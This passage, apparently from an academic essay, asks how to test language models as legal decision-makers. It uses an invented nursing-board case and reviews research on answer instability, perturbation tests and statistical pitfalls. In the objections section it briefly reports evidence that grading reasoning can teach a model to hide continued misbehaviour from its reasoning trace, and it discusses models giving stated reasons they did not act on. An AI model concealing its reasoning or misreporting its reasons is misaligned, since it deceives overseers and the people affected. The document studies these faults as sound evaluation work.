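According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen tested this by putting 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over a few months, and they also changed when Chen added irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable.

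Chen concludes that models fail as stand-ins for an ordinary reader. The effect of the remark about red supports that conclusion, because the remark gave no reason to answer differently. Changes over time are weaker evidence, because companies regularly update or replace their models, and a new answer may in effect come from a new decision-maker. Chen also claims that a person would probably give the same answer six months later. That is plausible for tomatoes, but the sentencing studies give less reason to expect it in hard cases.

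Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found even less stability. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a car's GPS device counts as an "accessory", and phrased each question in nine ways. The answer stayed the same across all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. A clerk who favoured revocation could reword the question until such a model gave that answer.

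The result exaggerates the problem for current models. Most of the models tested were small, several had only the first stage of training, and they answered without reasoning first. Some of the questions, such as whether you disagree that John is *not* covered, would also confuse people. But even GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in only 68 of the 138 disputes, which is poor for a tool that a judge might consult only once.

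A model's sensitivity to the parties' names is more worrying than its sensitivity to word order, because no court could accept a name as a reason for its decision. When Grimmelmann and colleagues swapped the names of the husband and wife in the divorce case, the chance that GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing date ranged from 18% to 49%.

Newer results depend heavily on the model and the task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded school mathematics problems. The typical model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original wording, but the figure ranged from 8% to 82% across models. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about values about 85% of the time, Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%.

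*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and versions.

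Some of that fall is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The researchers also built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, which matters little for a typed case file, and extra reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. The results therefore don't show that the best models read documents erratically, but they do show that a board should ask how often a model is right every time, because a high average can hide occasional failures on easy points.

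### Can you predict your own decision?

Some philosophers think that prediction and deliberation exclude each other in people too. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that you cannot assign probabilities to your own options while you are deciding what to do, which Levi described as deliberation crowding out prediction.

One of their arguments treats a probability as a betting rate. If you think there is a 70% chance of rain, you should be willing to pay up to 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Now suppose someone offers a board member a ticket that pays £1 if she votes to revoke, and £1 is too little to change her vote. She should be willing to pay any price below £1 if she is going to revoke, and nothing if she is going to retain. In neither case is 70p the most she should pay, so on this theory she has no probability for her own vote. Their other argument is that a forecast of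 her vote would be useless to her, because she needs reasons for and against revocation, and her expected vote is not a reason either way.

Critics including Wlodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject this conclusion. A bet on your own action is a poor measure of what you expect to do, because you control the action, but you may still have an expectation. A member who has voted to revoke in nine out of ten theft cases can expect to do so again while reading the next file with an open mind. The forecast may even be useful, if it prompts her to read the rehabilitation report more carefully.

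Even if Spohn and Levi are right, their thesis would not distinguish people from language models. It concerns a decision-maker's forecast of its own choice, and they accepted that other people can predict what a deliberator will do. The model's probability of 0.7 is a step in producing the answer and need not be a belief about what the answer will be.

A more serious worry is that the model only forecasts what a board would write, as the clerk did. A good forecaster and a good deliberator will often give the same answer, because good boards respond to good reasons. The two should give different answers when there is a strong argument that boards have usually overlooked.

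### Proofs and judgments

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a system can work by prediction and still reason correctly. Kelly and colleagues mention recent AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a recent formalisation of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns patterns in the prime numbers. The formalisation is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

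Machine-checked proofs make it hard to maintain Floridi and colleagues' claim that a language model "proves nothing" and does not follow the rules of inference. If a system that only imitates the look of proofs got each step right 90% of the time, its chance of producing a valid 1,000-step proof would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵. A checker that rejects bad steps along the way improves those odds, but the system still has to produce the valid steps itself.

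They could reply that the model only supplies candidate proofs and the checker does the proving. The checker does certify the result, but that doesn't explain how a model could find a long proof without keeping track, in some way, of which steps follow from which.

Success with proofs is weaker evidence about the nurse's case, partly because a proof's origin doesn't matter, while in law it matters how the decision-maker reached the decision. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that a proof is still a proof if the mathematician says it came in a divine message, but a judge who says the same about a judgment has admitted that it did not come from legal reasoning.

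A checker also lets researchers discard failures. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A model that nearly always fails can therefore produce excellent mathematics if a program checks its answers. The nursing board could have its model write 5,000 decisions about the nurse, but no program could identify which one to keep, so the board has to rely on what the model does on an ordinary run.

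Mathematicians who use Lean have also agreed in advance on what counts as a valid step. Two careful boards can agree on every fact about the nurse and still disagree about how much risk to patients a second chance is worth, without either making an identifiable mistake. Software could confirm that the missed drug test is in the file and that the statute allows revocation, but not that one missed test outweighs two years of clean ones.

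## Tests of what a decision-maker does

The nursing board can change the nurse's file and see whether its model's decision changes too. It has no program that can check the decision as Lean checks a proof. Changing the file is a functional test, which measures how a decision-maker behaves under controlled changes, whatever it is made of. Several scholars would judge AI by function and leave aside whether it "really" deliberates, but they disagree about what to measure.

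### Does the opinion persuade?

The best-known proposal, in Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), evaluates an AI judge only by its output. Volokh names the contest after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten human judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program would pass if it persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human contestant did. The standard is the average judge because that is whom the program would replace.

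Volokh chose persuasion as the test because experts often disagree about the correct result, but each can say whether an opinion convinced them. For findings of fact, he proposed instead using cases in which the organisers know the truth, for example because decisive evidence turned up later.

The AI judge he imagined would write the best opinion it could for every possible result and issue the most persuasive one. If R is the set of possible results and P(r) is the persuasiveness of the best opinion for result r, it chooses

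r* = the r in R with the largest P(r)

In the nurse's case, the model would write the strongest opinion for revoking the licence and the strongest for retaining it, then compare them. A model that wrote better about danger than about recovery would revoke too many licences, even though this process looks a little like weighing. Volokh trusts retired judges to notice such a bias because they have spent decades resisting skilled advocates.

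They could not detect an insincere reason, and Volokh doesn't ask them to. He accepts that the opinion need not be a true account of how the program reached its result, since people often can't say why they believed a witness either. This could harm the nurse. Suppose the board cites a missed drug test in its letter, so the nurse passes every test for a year and applies again. If the decision was based only on the theft, the new application will fail too.

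Volokh proposes a better way to detect prejudice. Testers would give the program the same facts with a witness's demographic details changed, clearing its memory between versions. If the results differed without a convincing explanation, developers would adjust the program.

*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) argues that textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law, have to welcome AI judges. It imagines a country founded in 2030 in which people write the laws and a language model applies them. The argument is strongest where a case depends on reading a text closely, so it is weaker for the nurse's case, which depends much more on whether the recovery will last.

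Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects the whole approach in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even an AI that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would be relying on correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This is a serious worry if those correlations sometimes lead to a different decision than the legal reasons would, but in that case a change to the case file can expose the difference. If the correlations and the legal reasons always lead to the same decision, the objection is no longer about the quality of the decisions.

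### Seven features of a process

Richardson and colleagues take almost the opposite view from Volokh. They hold that intelligence is the activity of trying, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of it. On their measure, someone with a worse answer can score higher if they reached it through a fuller process.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish three grades of equivalence between a machine and a person. Weak equivalence means the two produce the same outputs. Strong equivalence means their processes share seven features, even if each implements them differently. Hard equivalence means they follow the same step-by-step procedure using the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues use strong equivalence as their standard because they think a language model and a brain don't have hard equivalence and don't need it.

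Their ratings of current systems distinguish between carrying out a feature and only displaying it, which means producing output that looks as if the feature were there:

| Feature | How a nursing board might show it | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Members draft an order, see that it doesn't fit the evidence and redraft it | Carry it out, though reasoning models do so only on hard tasks |
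| Temporal extension | They return to the file a week later and rework their first view | Only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | They hold off because the rehabilitation report is out of date | Only display it |
| Feedback from the material | A document sends the inquiry in a new direction | Carry it out if they can use tools |
| Value-laden framing | They ask whether the case is about punishment or patient safety | Mostly lack it; automated research systems display it |
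| Accountability in dialogue | A colleague's objection changes how a member sees the case | Display it in some designs, such as debate |
| Formation | Years of cases change how a member approaches the next one | Mostly lack it; systems with memory files display it |

A system that reads its notes from an earlier session only appears to have temporal extension, because the notes preserve the earlier work and the system itself has not changed. Similarly, a model that declines to answer treats uncertainty as a reason to stop, whereas a person can stay uncertain and keep working on the problem.

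These ratings are the researchers' own judgments about nine idealised kinds of system. To measure the features directly, they propose "process audits" that give people and machines the same tasks and score how they go about them. The audits use four probes:

- An ill-posed problem lacks the information needed for a single answer. The board could remove the dates of the drug tests and ask whether the nurse is still in recovery. A good response points out the gap, considers other ways to see the problem and avoids a confident answer.
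- New information arrives partway through the task, and the audit scores whether the approach changes.
- Someone disputes the current answer. A good response deals with the substance of the objection and does not simply give way or add more text.
- The same or a related problem returns in a later session, without the stored record of the first. The audit scores whether anything learned carries over. For people, the gap would be weeks or months.

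Researchers have shown that behaviour can reveal differences in process. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus and Hardy compared people with AI agents on tasks involving decisions, working memory and planning. Measures of process distinguished the people from the agents even when both performed equally well. The average score was 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a nursing board doesn't need a model to be indistinguishable from a person.

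Some of the seven features also fit legal decisions badly. The statute largely sets the question the board must answer, and a board that substituted its own question could be acting unlawfully. A member who sits on only one case can deliberate about it without years of formation. Courts expect decision-makers to work from the file, so a judge who relies on notes is not just pretending to deliberate. None of the seven features requires that the decision be the same whatever the nurse's surname.

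### Six tests based on the legal criteria

Tests based on what courts and other institutions already demand would suit the board better:

| Test | Criterion | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | None by itself; it measures the effect of chance | The decision rarely changes |
| Change a material fact | Responding to relevant reasons | The decision changes in the expected direction, far more often than on repetition |
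| Change an irrelevant fact | Ignoring irrelevant reasons | The decision changes no more often than on repetition |
| Reorder the file | Considering all the material | The decision changes no more often than on repetition |
| Remove a stated reason | Giving the real reasons | The decision changes if the reason was supposed to be decisive |
| Add a strong new argument | Keeping an open mind | It changes more decisions than a weak argument of the same length |

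*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing version for law. It tested models on Chinese criminal cases, making some edits that should change which statutes apply, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, and others that should not, such as changing the defendant's sex or reordering the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its answer when it should. When the researchers added misleading material, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or an instruction to reach a particular verdict, the model's answer stayed the same in fewer than 6% of cases.

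That figure is alarming but probably overstates the problem. Each answer was a set of statutes, so adding or dropping one counted as a change. The formula also doesn't account for answers that would have changed if the researchers had rerun the same case.

Such changes are common. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models each of 500 legal questions 20 times. Claude 3.5 named different winners across runs on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Those models date from 2024, but newer ones vary too. In *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a medical AI agent handled 16 invented patients ten times each. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to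 23.7%.

An audit that ignores how often a model's answers change when the same test is repeated can mistake chance variation for the effect of an edit. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 7 and 5 of 90 contract labels in two comparisons that varied the amount or order of the requested output. But it also changed 6 and 9 of 90 labels when the researchers repeated two of the conditions unchanged.

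If a material edit rewrites a page and an irrelevant one changes a single word, the model may be reacting to the amount of new text rather than to its relevance. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) therefore compares rates of change only between edits of equal strength.

For the stated-reason test, the best evidence comes from medicine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested AI systems that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers rewrote the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied. The systems reversed their decisions in 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. Even if all the invalid edits were among the cases where the decision stayed the same, the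 best system would have reversed only about 81% of its decisions after valid edits (0.65 / 0.8).

The same researchers built an alternative called VERDICT, in which a language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical formulas and a separate program computes the result. If the translation is right, removing the decisive conditions always reverses the decision. This works well for rules like "stage IV cancer only". But it ties the result to the reasons by turning the decision into a calculation, and there is no formula for how much a missed drug test should count.

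### The nurse's case, with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the board collects 100 files like the nurse's and has its model decide each file once, then decide it again along with several edited versions. The decisive fact in the table is one that experts agree should reverse the first decision, such as two years of clean drug tests for a nurse whose licence the model had revoked.

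For comparison, panels of three experienced board members decide the same files. Each version goes to a different panel, because members would remember a case they had already seen. The table counts the files on which the decision differed from the first one:

| Change to the file (invented results) | Model | Model minus repeats | Human panels | Panels minus repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – | 24 | – |
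| Different surname | 11 | 3 | 31 | 7 |
| Different order | 10 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| Decisive fact | 75 | 67 | 66 | 42 |
| Stated reason removed | 48 | 40 | Not tested | – |
| Strong new argument | 45 | 37 | 60 | 36 |
| Weak argument, same length | 22 | 14 | 28 | 4 |

The model is more consistent than the panels and responds more reliably to decisive facts, but the panels are better at telling a strong argument from a weak one. Removing the model's stated reason changes fewer than half of its decisions, so its letters to nurses would often be misleading. A board with these results could use the model to look for inconsistencies in its own past decisions, but should not let the model decide cases or write the reasons.

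The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the 24 changes among the human panels include disagreements between different people, while the model's 8 come from a single system. Still, this is the variation that matters to a nurse, who gets one panel and can't choose it. The stated-reason test doesn't work across panels, because the second panel may never have relied on the first panel's reason. Testing the human panels would also take 700 panel decisions, which few boards could afford.

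The surname result is uncertain because, with 100 files, the model's excess of 3 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the board tolerates an effect of up to 5 points, it can't tell whether the model has passed. *Exact on Paper* (2026) describes a tool for a similar problem, checking whether technical shortcuts in running a model alter its answers. The tool reports a pass or a failure only when the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise reports an inconclusive result. It also needs at least three identical runs, because a background rate based on one pair can be very inaccurate. With 2,500 files and the same rates, the board's margin of error would fall to about 1.6 points and the model would pass.

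Subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose the board runs the nurse's own file 1,000 times and the model revokes the licence in 70% of runs, but in 80% when the nurse has a different surname. The probability that two runs on the original file disagree is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The probability that a run on the original disagrees with a run on the edited file is

(0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.38

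After subtraction, the surname seems to have reduced disagreement by 4 points, although it raised the chance of losing the licence by 10. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula. If p and q are the probabilities of revocation before and after the edit, the expected rate of disagreement is

d = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The rate of change between the two versions is their average background rate, here 0.37, plus the square of the edit's effect, here 0.01. A rate of change no higher than the background rate is therefore not evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the background rate on both versions and testing which way the decisions moved. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses a measure that counts only changes in a direction fixed beforehand. For the surname, the board should compare 70% with 80% directly.

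### Objections and replies

A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. Rmus and Hardy found that training models on measures of process made them behave more like people on the tasks used in training, but most of the benefit disappeared on other tasks. A board that relied on a published set of tests could therefore mistake a narrow, trained response for a general ability. It can reduce this risk by writing new files and new kinds of edits for each round and keeping them secret. But training to the test isn't always cheating, because a model trained to ignore surnames may also ignore them in files it has never seen, which is what the board wants.

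Training a model to give better-looking explanations is more dangerous. Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that grading a model's reasoning steps can teach it to keep misbehaving but leave the misbehaviour out of its reasoning trace. The board should therefore test stated reasons by changing the file, however good the explanation looks.

Any finite set of tests also leaves gaps. A file with 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible versions. If a model makes a serious mistake on one file in 1,000, a test of 100 files will miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). Most of the six tests look for changes in the model's answers, so they can miss a mistake it makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, some of the most consistent answers were the same wrong label every time. The board therefore also needs some cases with agreed correct answers.

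General testing can't close all these gaps, but the board could let the nurse's lawyer run the tests on the nurse's own file. The lawyer would then have evidence about this decision and could try an edit the board had never considered. The board would have to keep the exact version of the model that made the decision.

No one can set the thresholds from statistics alone. A tolerance of 5 points for surnames means accepting that a name may decide up to five cases in 100, and some people would reasonably accept none. *Exact on Paper* allows half a point, but for an engineering problem. Someone must also decide which facts are irrelevant. A surname clearly is, but board members might disagree about remorse or the patients' letters. Institutions already make such choices, as when courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a written threshold at least lets people see the choice and argue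 about it. The people who set the threshold should be accountable to the public, and a company selling the model is not.

People may fail these tests too, as some of the federal judges in Posner and Saran's comparisons did. A panel whose decision depends on a surname has still treated the nurse badly, however common the fault is, so human failures don't prove that the tests demand too much of machines. Volokh would let a program replace people once it matched their average. The invented results show a problem with that rule, since a model can beat the panels on consistency and still do worse at recognising a weak argument, which a single average would hide. The board would do better to set a minimum for each test and apply it to people too where it can.

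A high score does not give a model the authority to decide. Volokh agrees that AI judges in most American courts would need constitutional authorisation, and he thinks it should follow long experience with AI as a drafter, adviser and arbitrator. Good test results could persuade a legislature to grant that authority. Until it does, even a model that passes every test has no power over the nurse's licence.
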